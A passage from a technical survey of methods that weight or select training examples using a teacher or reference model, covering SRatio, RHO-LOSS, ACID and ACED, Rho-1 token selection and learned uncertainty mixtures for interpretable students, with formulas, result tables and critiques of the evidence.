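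However, examples just inside the cut-off have the highest weights in the dataset, so a tiny change in either model's confidence can move an example from the highest weight to none. *PACED* (Xu, Sang and colleagues, 2026) uses a smoother weighting. It trains small language models on mathematics problems and weights each problem by p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of the student's attempts that are correct. The weight is highest when the student succeeds half the time and falls gradually to zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

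The third example in the table is hard for both models, yet it counts twice as much as the easy one. A hard example can get a large weight when the student is even less confident in its label than the teacher is, although Dhurandhar and colleagues expected examples the teacher finds hard to tend to get low weights, because the numerator is small. If a photograph has the wrong label, and the teacher gives that label a probability of 0.02 and the student 0.005, the weight is 4. More often, a weak student will spread its probability across the labels more evenly than its teacher does. If it gave the wrong label 0.2, the weight would be only 0.1. Whether SRatio suppresses a wrong label therefore depends on the student's confidence in it as well as the teacher's, whereas ProfWeight suppresses it whenever the teacher doubts it.

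The denominator can also become uninformative, because the first student scores the same examples it trained on. If the student fits them almost perfectly, its confidence is close to one on all of them, and the ratio reduces to the teacher's average confidence, which is the weight ProfWeight uses. SRatio therefore differs most from ProfWeight when the student is too limited to fit its training data.

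### Graded classifiers

Probes exist only for neural networks, so Dhurandhar and colleagues generalised them to what they call graded classifiers, a series of versions of the teacher that runs from crude to complete. Formally, classifiers ζ₁ to ζₙ are δ-graded if

$$\zeta_1(x) \le \zeta_2(x) \le \dots \le \zeta_n(x)$$

for a set of inputs with a total probability of at least δ. If δ is 0.9, for example, confidence in the correct class never falls from one version to the next for at least 90% of inputs.

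Boosted trees have a natural order because the algorithm adds them one at a time. In the experiments, the teacher was an ensemble of 100 trees, so its graded classifiers were the first 10 trees, the first 20, and so on up to all 100. The trees in a random forest are trained independently, so the researchers ranked them by accuracy and started with the worst, adding better trees to each larger group. They also suggest ways to simplify other models, such as setting the least important coefficients of a linear model to zero.

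As with probes, averaging over the stages can separate examples on which the complete teacher is equally confident. This could matter a lot for tree ensembles, which often fit their training data very closely. But the algorithm never checks the inequality in the definition. It chooses versions by their error and averages them, so any collection of sufficiently accurate classifiers would work.

### The lemma

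The theoretical argument for SRatio is an upper bound on the student's loss. Let p be the probability that the student being trained gives to an example's label, and let r be the teacher's confidence divided by that of the first student. The lemma uses the weight

$$v = \max\big(1, \min(r, \beta)\big)$$

which is the ratio clipped to lie between 1 and the cut-off. It states that

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log p] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[\,v \cdot (-\log p)\,] \;-\; \mathbb{E}[\log \min(r,\beta)] \;+\; \log \beta$$

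where the expectation is an average over examples. The last two terms don't depend on the student being trained, so minimising the right-hand side means minimising the weighted loss.

The proof takes three steps. For a single example, adding and subtracting the same logarithm gives

$$-\log p = \log\frac{\min(r,\beta)}{p} - \log \min(r,\beta)$$

Replacing min(r, β) with v in the first term can only increase it, because v is at least as large. Finally,

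$$\log\frac{v}{p} = \log v + \log\frac{1}{p} \;\le\; \log \beta + v\log\frac{1}{p}$$

because v lies between 1 and β and the logarithm of 1/p is never negative. Averaging over the examples gives the lemma.

The lemma is correct but isn't very informative. Cross-entropy is never negative, so multiplying it by a weight of one or more can't reduce it, and the weighted loss is already an upper bound without the other two terms. Those terms add up to the average of log(β/min(r, β)), which is never negative, so they only loosen the bound. Suppose the cut-off is 10, the ratio is 3 and the student gives the label a probability of 0.3. The student's loss is then 1.20, the weighted loss is 3.61 and the lemma's bound is 4.82. Any other weights of at least one, even random ones, would also give an upper bound, so the lemma gives no reason to use the teacher.

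The lemma's weights also differ from the ones SRatio uses. For the four examples in the table, the lemma's weights are 1, 3, 2 and 10, while the algorithm's are 1, 3, 2 and 0. The two also differ when the teacher is less confident than the student. If the teacher gives a label 0.1 and the student gives it 0.5, the ratio is 0.2, which the lemma raises to 1 and the algorithm leaves at 0.2. With weights below one, the weighted loss can be smaller than the ordinary loss, so it is no longer an upper bound. According to the published abstract, the weighted loss bounds the teacher's loss, but the inequality is about the student's.

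A bound on training loss wouldn't establish better generalisation, and ordinary training already minimises that loss directly. Dhurandhar and colleagues answer the second point by arguing that greedy algorithms such as CART don't reach the lowest possible training loss, so an accurate teacher's weights may help them. This is plausible, but the lemma doesn't prove it.

### Six small datasets

The main experiments cover the same 24 combinations as the tests of final-confidence weighting: six public datasets, each with boosted trees or a random forest as the teacher and a single tree or a linear support-vector machine (SVM) as the student. Dhurandhar and colleagues trained on a random 70% of each dataset, tested on the rest, and repeated this ten times. They chose the margin and the cut-off by cross-validation.

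The table gives test errors in per cent, averaged here over the two teachers. "Final confidence" means weighting by the complete teacher's confidence alone. The last column gives the share of training examples whose weights changed by more than 1% when the researchers divided by the student's confidence.

| Dataset (examples) | Student | Unweighted | Final confidence | SRatio | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
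| Ovarian cancer (216) | Tree | 15.62 | 14.84 | 14.83 | 8.6% |
| | SVM | 1.56 | 1.56 | 1.56 | 6.6% |
| Heart disease (303) | Tree | 23.88 | 24.44 | 22.77 | 92.0% |
| | SVM | 17.22 | 16.95 | 16.72 | 99.1% |
| Ionosphere (351) | Tree | 10.95 | 11.42 | 9.50 | 37.4% |
| | SVM | 12.38 | 12.14 | 10.95 | 90.7% |
| Waveform (5,000) | Tree | 25.43 | 25.27 | 25.06 | 44.9% |
| | SVM | 14.70 | 14.50 | 13.22 | 99.7% |
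| Musk (6,598) | Tree | 4.49 | 4.46 | 3.98 | 7.5% |
| | SVM | 6.11 | 6.19 | 5.51 | 13.9% |
| Human activity (10,299) | Tree | 7.93 | 7.54 | 6.91 | 5.9% |
| | SVM | 14.56 | 14.08 | 13.92 | 29.5% |

SRatio was the best method in 14 of the 24 combinations and tied for best in the other ten. It reduced error relative to unweighted training in 21 combinations and left it unchanged in three. The average reduction was 0.8 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for weighting by final confidence. On Musk, a dataset of molecules, the single tree matched its boosted teacher's error of 4.06%.

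The published 95% confidence intervals look too narrow for the smallest datasets. Each ionosphere test set has about 105 examples, so an error of 11% should vary by about three points from one split to the next by chance alone. The average of ten splits should then have an interval of nearly ±2 points, but the published interval for the unweighted tree is ±0.4. The gains may still be real if all methods share the same splits, because differences between methods then vary less than the errors themselves. The reductions on Musk and human activity, between 0.4 and 1.3 points in individual combinations, are more trustworthy because the test sets contain thousands of examples.

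It isn't clear which part of SRatio produced the gains. It differs from final-confidence weighting in the ratio, the graded classifiers and the cut-off, and it has two tuned settings where the simpler method has none. The human activity results suggest that the ratio isn't the whole explanation. Dividing by the tree's confidence noticeably changed only 5.9% of the weights, yet SRatio's error was 0.6 points lower than with final-confidence weighting. Either those few examples were very influential or the graded classifiers produced much of the gain. The ratio is a more likely cause for the SVM on waveform data, where almost every weight changed and error fell by 1.3 points. Testing the ratio with only the complete teacher in the numerator would separate its effect from that of the graded classifiers.

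The experiments also don't test a version without a teacher, which would weight each example by one divided by the student's confidence, with the same cut-off. When the teacher is confident about nearly everything, these weights are almost the same as SRatio's. In the earlier example, the balancing of cats and dogs came entirely from dividing by the student's confidence, so some of the benefit could be possible without a teacher.

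At the best cut-offs, SRatio gave a weight of zero to fewer than 1% of the training examples in every case, so hardly any of its effect can come from dropping large numbers of hard examples. The few it drops could still matter, since they would otherwise have the largest weights. If one example in a hundred had a weight of 18 and the rest had a weight of one, that example would account for 15% of the total weight.

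To understand why the weights work, Dhurandhar and colleagues also counted how many of the nearest neighbours of high-weight points had zero, intermediate or high weights. This can help distinguish isolated oddities from whole regions that the student handles badly. The counts need to be compared with the overall frequencies, because when fewer than 1% of points have a weight of zero, few neighbours will have one by chance. The analysis also can't establish that the high weights caused the lower error.

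### CIFAR-10

For images, Dhurandhar and colleagues reused ProfWeight's CIFAR-10 setup, with its 18 probes as the graded classifiers. SRatio brought the three-, five- and seven-block students to 77.23%, 80.14% and 81.89% accuracy. These results are 3.1 to 4.4 points above unweighted training, but only 0.6 to 0.9 points above training with averaged probe weights. ProfWeight's learned weights did slightly better than SRatio for the smallest student.

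Most of the improvement therefore comes from the teacher's confidence, and the student's contribution is modest. If the students overfitted their training images, their confidence on those images would have been close to 1, and the ratio close to the teacher's confidence alone. The students' confidences on these images would show whether this happened.

The comparison with distillation is again weak because it uses the same poor results from 2018. *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness*, a 2026 study of residual networks, cites evidence that training choices such as duration and consistent image augmentation can matter more than the choice of distillation method. On the six small datasets, the substitute for distillation was even cruder, with students trained on the teacher's predicted labels instead of the true ones. Students that fitted the teacher's probabilities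 by regression did worse.

### Disagreement about which examples are similar

Two models can also disagree about which images resemble each other, even when they are equally confident in every label. Mugisha and Irakiza (2026), in *Representational Difference Distillation*, base their weights on this kind of disagreement. For each training image, they rank all the others by similarity, once using the teacher's activations in the layer before the output and once using the student's. If image j has rank a for the teacher and rank b for the student, as a neighbour of image i, their disagreement and the resulting score for image i are

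$$d_{ij} = \tanh\left(0.1 \cdot \frac{a-b}{\min(a,b)+1}\right), \qquad c_i = \operatorname*{mean}_{j \ne i}\; 2\cosh(0.8\, d_{ij})$$

Dividing by the smaller rank makes near neighbours matter most. An image that is the teacher's 10th nearest neighbour and the student's 1,000th contributes 2.67 to the average, while one ranked 20,000th by the teacher and 25,000th by the student contributes almost exactly 2, the value for perfect agreement. Each example's weight is its score divided by the average score in the batch.

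This weight multiplies a contrastive loss, which pulls the student's representation of an image towards that of an image only the teacher places nearby and pushes it away from those of images only the student places nearby. The ordinary loss on the labels stays unweighted. Unlike SRatio, the method recalculates its weights during training, every 20 passes through the data. It also ignores the labels when scoring and has no cut-off, so an image the student can never place correctly keeps its high weight.

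On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the student reached 75.58% accuracy with this method, compared with 72.93% with ordinary distillation and 75.45% with the existing contrastive method it modifies. The teacher reached 79.42%. Each figure comes from a single run, and Mugisha and Irakiza regard the two contrastive methods as equally good. They didn't test the weights separately from the new way of choosing which images to pull together and push apart. The weights probably had little effect, because every score must lie between 2 and 2.67, so one image can count at most 34% more than another in the same batch.

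Mugisha and Irakiza conclude that weighting works better than filtering, because a variant trained only on the 15% of images with the least disagreement reached 59.49%. That variant also used a different loss and far fewer images at a time, and they didn't compare it with one trained on a random 15% of images. Its poor result may be due more to the small subset than to the choice of easy images.

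## Choosing batches by the gap between student loss and reference-model loss

SRatio sets its example weights by comparing the teacher with a student that has already finished training, and keeps them fixed while the student trains again. But the examples worth training on change as a student learns. RHO-LOSS ("reducible holdout loss") makes a similar comparison at every training step, and selects examples instead of weighting them. Mindermann and colleagues designed it to save time when there is more data than anyone can train on.

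Papers on this method call the scoring model a reference model. Unlike a typical teacher, it can be smaller and less accurate than the student, although later work uses larger reference models.

### The selection rule

The reference model first learns from held-out data, meaning examples kept out of the student's training set. It then scores all of the student's training examples once. After that, each training step has four parts:

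1. Draw a large random batch, for example 320 examples.
2. Compute the student's current loss on each one.
3. Subtract the reference model's loss.
4. Train the student on the 32 examples with the largest gaps and skip the others.

Three examples show how this works:

| Example | Student's loss | Reference's loss | Gap | Student's confidence | Reference's confidence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
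| Already learned | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 95% | 96% | 1.01 |
| Wrongly labelled | 2.5 | 2.4 | 0.1 | 8% | 9% | 1.11 |
| Learnable | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 14% | 82% | 6.05 |

Choosing by the largest gap between student loss and reference-model loss picks the learnable example. Choosing by the highest student loss alone would pick the wrongly labelled example, and choosing by the lowest reference-model loss alone would pick the one the student already knows.

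The gap is the logarithm of the ratio in the last column. If S is the student's confidence and R the reference model's,

$$\ell_S - \ell_R = -\log S + \log R = \log\frac{R}{S}$$

Ranking examples by the gap is therefore the same as ranking them by SRatio's ratio, except that S keeps changing. SRatio drops examples with ratios above its cut-off, whereas RHO-LOSS trains on those with the largest ratios first. Both choices can make sense, because a large ratio early in training usually means that the student hasn't learned the example yet, whereas after training it may mean that the student never will. RHO-LOSS's choice could hurt a very small student, because an example beyond its capacity would keep a large gap and take up a place in the batch on every pass through the data.

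The rule also has no minimum score. If a batch contained only examples like the first two in the table, RHO-LOSS would rank the wrongly labelled ones higher.

### Where the rule comes from

Ideally, each step would use whichever example most reduces the loss on held-out data. Trying every candidate would be far too slow, but Bayes' rule offers a shortcut. Let D be the data the student has trained on so far, H the held-out set, and (x, y) a candidate. Then

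$$\log p(y_H \mid x_H, D \cup (x,y)) = \log p(y \mid x, D, H) - \log p(y \mid x, D) + \log p(y_H \mid x_H, D)$$

The left side measures how well the model would predict the held-out labels after learning the candidate. The last term is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The other two terms are the candidate's loss under a model trained on D minus its loss under a model trained on both D and H. The candidates that help most in predicting the held-out labels are therefore those whose loss falls most when H is added to the training data.

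This is exact only for ideal Bayesian learning. Mindermann and colleagues make three approximations: they train networks by ordinary gradient descent, train the reference model on H alone, and let it be smaller than the student. On handwritten digits, they compared the resulting rankings with those of a version that needed much more computation, since it used five networks and trained them to convergence at each step. The rank correlation was about 0.75 with the first approximation, 0.63 with the first two and 0.51 with all three, so the practical rule follows the ideal one only loosely.

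The second approximation, keeping the reference model fixed, seems to help. On CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the labels wrong, the student reached 88.6% accuracy with a fixed reference model and 86.1% with one that also trained on the selected examples. Those examples were chosen for the student, and training on them made the reference model worse. The question isn't settled, though, because a newer method called BLADE keeps its reference model synchronised with training, according to *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (2026).

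Wei, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Model Steering*, object that the original derivation doesn't guarantee better generalisation. They propose minimising a weighted average of the gaps, using the worst-case weights among those that stay close to uniform. Depending on how one measures closeness, this amounts to training on the examples with the k largest gaps or to giving each example a weight proportional to

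$$\exp\left(\frac{\ell_S - \ell_R}{\tau}\right) = \left(\frac{R}{S}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

When τ is 1, the weight is proportional to the ratio itself. This weighting is the same as SRatio's, except that it has no cut-off and the student changes during training.

The bound on the student's error depends on how much the gap varies between examples. The equivalent bound without a reference model depends on how much the loss varies, which should be larger if the two models have high loss on the same examples. But the bound also has a term that grows with the model's complexity. For a complexity (VC dimension) of one million and 192 million examples, that term is about 33 times the whole range of the loss, so the bound guarantees nothing. A further result, that the student needs far less data to match the reference model, assumes that the student could represent the reference model exactly, which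 a small student of a large teacher usually can't.

### Speed and accuracy

Mindermann and colleagues tested RHO-LOSS mainly on image classification. Their largest dataset was Clothing-1M, about a million web images of clothes, many of them mislabeled. CINIC-10 is a set of small images, and CoLA asks whether sentences are grammatical. In the rows marked "noisy", the researchers changed a tenth of the labels at random.

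| Dataset | Target accuracy | Epochs to target, random | Epochs to target, RHO-LOSS | Final accuracy, random | Final accuracy, highest loss | Final accuracy, RHO-LOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing-1M | 69% | 30 | 2 | 70% | 65% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 79 | 39 | 87% | 90% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10, noisy | 75% | 62 | 27 | 85% | 28% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.5% | 133 | 77 | 54% | 42% | 61% |
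| CIFAR-100, noisy | 47.5% | 116 | 65 | 50% | 4% | 60% |
| CINIC-10 | 77.5% | 97 | 38 | 80% | 36% | 83% |
| CINIC-10, noisy | 67.5% | 38 | 17 | 78% | 16% | 82% |
| CoLA | 75% | 34 | 3 | 76% | 78% | 80% |

On Clothing-1M, RHO-LOSS needed 18 times fewer steps on average across several network designs. All 40 training runs used the same reference model, which had trained on only a tenth of the data and was 62% accurate.

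The gains in final accuracy are less impressive than they look. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the reference model trained on half of the data and the students on the other half, so RHO-LOSS used information from images that the student trained with random selection never had. The ProfWeight experiment on CIFAR-10 had the same problem. In a fairer test, the researchers trained one reference model on each half, had it score the other half, and trained the students on everything. RHO-LOSS then reached 92.2% on CIFAR-10 against 90.8% for random selection. On CIFAR-100 it reached 68.1% against 67.8%, an advantage of 0.3 points, down from seven. More of the speed-up remained, with RHO-LOSS reaching 90% on CIFAR-10 in 47 epochs instead of 177.

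The results for wrong labels are stronger. Selecting the examples with the highest loss worked very badly on noisy data, while RHO-LOSS lost at most about one point. It also worked well on handwritten digits when the researchers relabelled half the examples in the most easily confused classes, and when they used deliberately ambiguous digits. RHO-LOSS would have more trouble avoiding systematic errors if the reference model's training data contained them, because the reference model would learn to predict the wrong labels.

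In a version of CIFAR-100 in which 80 of the classes kept only 6% of their images, RHO-LOSS chose somewhat fewer images from these classes than random selection did, because the reference model had seen few of them. This is reasonable if the classes are just as rare when the model is used, but Mindermann and colleagues warn that it could harm minority groups and suggest training the reference model on balanced data. *REDUCR* (2023) instead changes the selection rule to protect the class with the worst accuracy. In its tests on CINIC-10, removing either the student's loss or the reference model's loss lowered accuracy on the worst class, which supports using both. Removing the student's loss lowered it the most.

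### Larger reference models for image-text students

Mindermann and colleagues saw little benefit from larger reference models. A convolutional network with 21 times fewer parameters than the student worked about as well as one the student's size. Large reference models might even hurt training by choosing examples that a small student can't learn.

Udandarao, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2024) found in *Active Data Curation Effectively Distills Large-Scale Multimodal Models* that larger reference models can help. Their students were small image-text models, which learn to match each image in a batch to its caption and can then classify images by comparing them with written class names. Their method, ACID, draws about 164,000 image-caption pairs at each step and trains on a fifth of them. It samples pairs with a probability that rises with the exponential of the loss gap, and so with the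 ratio of the two models' confidences. Because a pair's difficulty depends on the other captions in the batch, ACID builds the batch in stages and updates the scores after each one.

The researchers tried six sizes of reference model, from "tiny" to "giant", and every size improved on random batches. The best reference model was two sizes larger than the student for the tiny and small students, and three sizes larger for the "base" student. Beyond that, performance levelled off. Capacity therefore limits which reference model is useful, but the limit is well above the student's own size.

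With three billion training samples, the methods compared as follows. ImageNet is a test of image classification and COCO of matching images to captions.

| Method | Average of 27 tests | ImageNet | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random batches | 60.1 | 63.6 | 42.4 |
| High student loss | 60.2 | 63.5 | 42.7 |
| Distillation | 62.0 | 66.1 | 47.3 |
| RHO-LOSS | 62.6 | 65.9 | 49.4 |
| JEST | 64.4 | 68.7 | 53.4 |
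| ACID | 65.8 | 71.0 | 53.6 |

JEST, an earlier method, also chooses the batch jointly, so its lead over RHO-LOSS suggests that joint selection matters for image-text training. The differences are unlikely to be due to chance, because Udandarao and colleagues chose the 27 tests so that their average score would vary by less than 0.15 points between repeated runs.

A simpler version of ACID, which ignores the student and favours pairs on which the reference model has low loss, also beat random batches and distillation. This is surprising because selecting by the reference model's loss alone gave Mindermann and colleagues only 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 87% for random selection. They always took the top tenth of each batch, so their student repeatedly trained on the same easy images. ACID's random sampling keeps some harder pairs, and web captions probably include many mismatches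 that are worth avoiding.

### Selection as distillation, and the two combined

Udandarao and colleagues describe the simpler version as "implicit distillation". If the chance of selecting an example is proportional to the reference model's confidence in its label, the expected loss is proportional to a sum of terms of the form

$$-\sum_i p_i\, y_i \log q_i = -p_{y} \log q_{y}$$

where p and q are the probabilities from the reference model and the student, and the label vector y is one for the correct answer and zero for all others. They interpret the left side as distillation with the product of p and y as the target. But only the correct answer's term survives, so this is simply last-layer weighting, without the information that soft labels carry about wrong answers.

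ACID and distillation should therefore complement each other, and the experiments support this. ACID beat distillation by more than five points on matching images to captions, but did worse on four of the 27 tests, including recognising car models and textures. The combined method, ACED, trains on ACID's batches with both the ordinary loss and a distillation loss. It outperformed either method alone, as well as ACID with two reference models and distillation with two teachers, so the benefit doesn't come just from having a second model. Applying the distillation loss to the selected batch worked better than applying it to a separate random batch.

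After training on 13 billion samples, three ACED models averaged 64.0, 69.7 and 70.9 on the 27 tests. The comparable MobileCLIP models, which use distillation and synthetic captions, averaged 63.6, 67.9 and 69.8 and needed 5% to 12% more computation per use. The models also differ in architecture and training data, so these comparisons are weaker evidence about selection than the controlled tests. Udandarao and colleagues note that they tested only this kind of image-text training and that results might differ for ordinary image classification.

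### The cost of scoring

Every method of this kind uses computation on examples that it then discards. RHO-LOSS scores ten candidates for each one it trains on. Scoring takes about a third as much computation as training, so each step takes about 4.3 times as much as an ordinary one. RHO-LOSS must therefore cut the number of steps by more than that factor to save computation. On Clothing-1M, it reduced total computation by a factor of 2.7, even with the reference model included. On CIFAR-10, going from 79 epochs to 39 would still mean roughly twice the computation of ordinary training. RHO-LOSS could still save time there, because extra machines can score candidates in parallel.

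Each ACID step takes 7/3 as much computation as an ordinary one if the reference model's outputs are already stored. ACID still needs less computation overall, because it did better after three billion samples than distillation did after 13 billion. Storing the outputs helps less when a language model sees each text only once. The compute formula in *Irreducible Curriculum for Language Model Pretraining* (2023) includes a pass of the reference model over every candidate, which makes a small reference model attractive. In the translation fine-tuning experiments of *Dynamic Jointly Batch Selection for Data Efficient Machine Translation Fine-Tuning* (2025), a much smaller reference model still beat random selection, with slight instability at the start.

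Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023), in *No Train No Gain*, tested RHO-LOSS on a 120-million-parameter version of the language model BERT and found no benefit. They gave each method the same time on one graphics card, not counting time spent on the reference model. After six hours, the RHO-LOSS model averaged 75.7 on GLUE, a set of language tests, against 77.1 for ordinary training. After 24 hours, the scores were 77.8 and 78.3, a difference within the random variation between runs.

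Even when Kaddour and colleagues ignored the time spent on selection, which made training take 5.3 times as long, RHO-LOSS reached only a slightly better validation loss than ordinary training (2.19 against 2.21) and a worse GLUE score (77.2 against 77.8). They had carefully tuned ordinary training and let its learning rate decay fully within the time limit. Mindermann and colleagues used default settings, so some of their speed-up might disappear against a better-tuned baseline. The data may matter too, because the BERT models were trained on less than one full pass of web text, which left no repeated examples to skip, and each score was an average over a passage that could mix useful and useless words.

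### Selecting single tokens

Language models predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the gap can be computed for each token. In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) began by tracking token losses during ordinary training of a 1.1-billion-parameter model on mathematical web pages. The loss fell substantially for only 26% of tokens, stayed low for 51%, stayed high for 11% and rose for 12%.

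The method trains a reference model on a small, high-quality dataset, then trains the student on a larger one, counting the loss only for the tokens with the largest gaps between student loss and reference-model loss. The student still reads the other tokens as context. In the main experiments, both models started from the same base model, so the reference model was no larger than the student. For the 1.1-billion-parameter model, 60% of the tokens counted towards the loss. Its average accuracy on nine tests, mostly of mathematics, was 38.1%, compared with 21.6% after ordinary training on the same pages. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 66.2% and 55.8%.

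Much of this gain probably comes from the reference model's data, half a billion tokens of curated and synthetic mathematics that the ordinary model never saw. When Lin and colleagues trained the reference model on the same web pages as the student, selection raised average accuracy on six tests from 21.5% to 24.8% at best. That experiment used slightly different scores, so the comparison isn't exact. Fine-tuning both of the smaller models from the main experiment on the same 69,000 worked solutions also narrowed the difference, to 56.9% against 50.7% on seven tests.

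Token selection needs no extra passes through the student, which computes every token's loss anyway. But it saves little computation, because the student still has to process the unselected tokens. The reference model adds more computation. *Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training* (2025), which applies token selection to training on human preferences, argues that a larger reference model selects better tokens but that this benefit has to be weighed against the extra computation. *ssToken* (2025) also calls for more practical alternatives.

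A comparison in *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* (2026) is less favourable to the method. It covers fine-tuning of Llama-3.2-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters, for mathematics:

| Training | MATH | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.6% | 45.5% |
| All tokens | 16.7% | 40.8% |
| Random tokens | 11.3% | 45.3% |
| Rho-1's selection | 14.7% | 44.9% |

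The model learned less mathematics from tokens selected by the gap than from all tokens, but it kept more of its general ability. Random selection preserved that ability equally well, so the benefit of using the reference model was that selecting by the gap scored 3.4 points higher on MATH than selecting at random.

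## Learning the mix of easy and hard examples for small interpretable models

ProfWeight, SRatio and RHO-LOSS all use a formula chosen in advance to decide which examples count most. In *Learning Interpretable Models Using an Oracle*, Ghose and Ravindran (2019) search for the best mix instead. They score each example by how uncertain an accurate teacher (the "oracle") is about it, then try many mixtures of low- and high-uncertainty examples and keep the one that produces the best student. Their students are shallow decision trees and linear models with few terms, kept small so that people can understand them.

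The measure of performance is F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's predictions of a class that are right) with recall (the share of that class's examples the model finds). F1 is averaged over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. On an artificial dataset with two classes, a teacher made of boosted trees had an F1 of 0.84, and an ordinary decision tree of depth 5, meaning at most five splits in a row, had 0.63. The same kind of tree trained on the learned mixture reached 0.77, closing two thirds of the gap.

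### Scoring the examples

The uncertainty score is one minus the margin between the teacher's two most probable classes:

$$u(x) = 1 - \big(p_{(1)}(x) - p_{(2)}(x)\big)$$

If the teacher gives three classes 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, the uncertainty is 0.95. If it gives them 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the uncertainty is 0.15. Ghose and Ravindran prefer this measure to entropy because entropy reaches its maximum only when every class is equally likely. With 26 classes, an even split between two of them has only 21% of the maximum entropy, even though the example lies on the boundary between those two classes.

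Like an entropy-based weight, this score ignores the example's label, so the method can't identify wrong labels. A mislabelled example looks easy if the teacher is sure of another class.

The method then spreads the scores evenly between 0 and 1 while keeping their order. The lowest twentieth of the scores goes between 0 and 0.05, the next twentieth between 0.05 and 0.10, and so on. The aim was to make the search easier, but this also helps when the teacher is overconfident. ProfWeight would give almost identical weights to examples with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999, whereas this method can move their scores far apart if many other examples fall between them.

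### Seven parameters and a search

A mixture of Beta distributions determines how often the method draws examples with each uncertainty. A Beta distribution is a curve between 0 and 1 that can peak almost anywhere, depending on two shape parameters. Tuning each curve separately would take too many parameters, so the method draws the curves' shapes at random from two shared distributions and tunes only those. The search has seven parameters, however many features the data has:

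| Parameter | What it controls | Range |
|---|---|---|
| p₀ | Share of the sample drawn uniformly from the original data | 0 to 1 |
| Nₛ | Size of the sample | 400 to 10,000 |
| α | Number of curves in the mixture, about 5α + 2 | 0.1 to 99.6 |
| a, b | Distribution of the first shape parameter | 0.1 to 10 each |
| a′, b′ | Distribution of the second shape parameter | 0.1 to 10 each |

The procedure is as follows:

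1. Split the data into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing.
2. Train the teacher on the training data, calibrate its probabilities, and score the training examples.
3. Choose values for the seven parameters, at random the first time.
4. Draw a sample with those values, train a student of the chosen size on it, and measure its F1 on the validation data.
5. Repeat step 4 twice more and average the three scores.
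6. Use the scores so far to choose more promising values, and return to step 4 until the budget of trials runs out.
7. Test the student with the best validation score.

If the sample size is 2,000 and p₀ is 0.3, the method draws 600 examples uniformly and 1,400 according to their uncertainty. It can draw the same example more than once, so the number of times an example is drawn acts as its weight.

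Step 6 uses Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of how the parameters affect the score and uses it to choose which values to try next. This method needs no gradients, so it works for decision trees, and it can handle the noise from random sampling.

### Gains by dataset and model size

Ghose and Ravindran tested the method on 13 public datasets, using 10,000 examples from each. The table shows relative gains in F1 over ordinary training, in per cent, with boosted trees as the teacher. A dash means that an unrestricted tree was shallower than the given depth.

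| Dataset (classes) | Linear, 1 term | 3 terms | 5 terms | 10 terms | Tree, depth 1 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 | Depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor faults (11) | 215.7 | 194.6 | 94.4 | 49.7 | 0.0 | 81.9 | 19.3 | 0.7 |
| Vehicle sounds (3) | 173.3 | 63.8 | 33.9 | 9.2 | 12.3 | 2.9 | 3.2 | – |
| Letters (26) | 51.3 | 62.3 | 33.6 | 14.1 | 3.6 | 24.1 | 28.2 | 2.0 |
| Forest types (7) | 42.9 | 19.0 | 2.9 | 6.4 | 146.2 | 51.8 | 5.7 | 0.0 |
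| Higgs bosons (2) | 30.8 | 12.0 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.0 | – |
| Phishing sites (2) | 0.0 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The largest percentage gains are for models that were very poor to begin with. For motor faults, the one-term linear model's F1 rose from about 0.14 to 0.44. On a two-class version of the forest data, it rose from about 0.38 to 0.68, where always predicting the same class would score 0.33.

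As models grow, gains shrink faster for trees than for linear models, presumably because one more level can double the number of leaves, while one more term adds a single coefficient. For vehicle sounds, a linear model with two terms was at least as good as an ordinary one with 12. Linear models scored 0.57 and trees 0.16 on an index of how far the method can shrink a model without losing accuracy, which runs from 0 (not at all) to 1. The students almost never outperformed their teachers.

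The teacher and student can also use different inputs. In one experiment, the teacher was a recurrent neural network that read surnames letter by letter and predicted one of 18 nationalities, while the student was a decision tree that checked for short strings of letters. The method raised the tree's F1 by 83% at depth 3 and by 12% at depth 9. For Polish names, F1 rose from 0.06 to 0.23. The ordinary tree in effect labelled any name with a "k" and no "v" as Polish, which found 86% of the Polish names, but only 3% of the names it labelled Polish were Polish. The new tree checked for "ski", which raised that share to 25% but found only 21% of the Polish names. Someone who wanted to find as many Polish names as possible would therefore prefer the ordinary tree.

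### Mixtures against the most uncertain examples

A simpler policy would train only on the examples that confuse the teacher most. Ghose and Ravindran tested a strong version of this policy. It starts with the ten most uncertain examples and adds the next ten at each stage until it has used all the training data. It trains a student at every stage and keeps the one that performs best on the validation set.

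The score for comparing the two methods is the difference between their gains divided by the larger gain, so gains of 20% and 10% give a score of 0.5. The learned mixture's average score was 0.51 for linear models and 0.50 for trees. It did better in 91% of cases for linear models and 73% for trees.

However, these figures use whichever teacher, boosted trees or a random forest, gave the more favorable comparison in each case, which a user couldn't know in advance. With boosted trees alone, the averages fall to 0.37 and 0.21, and the learned mixture did better for 74% of linear models but only 52% of trees. With the random forest alone, it did better for 72% of linear models and 61% of trees. The mixture is clearly better for linear models but only modestly better for trees.

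Most of the learned distributions peak at both low and high uncertainty, which suggests that the best sample combines easy and hard examples. But some of these peaks may exist only because the dataset has many examples with those scores, so Ghose and Ravindran also divided by the number of examples at each score. After this adjustment, the distributions for trees covered the whole range, with an occasional slight preference for uncertain examples. Those for linear models varied widely across datasets and sizes. In one case the best sample contained only highly uncertain examples, and there the simpler policy did equally well. The experiments support tuning the mixture for each problem, but they don't provide a reusable ratio of easy to hard examples.

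### Density trees

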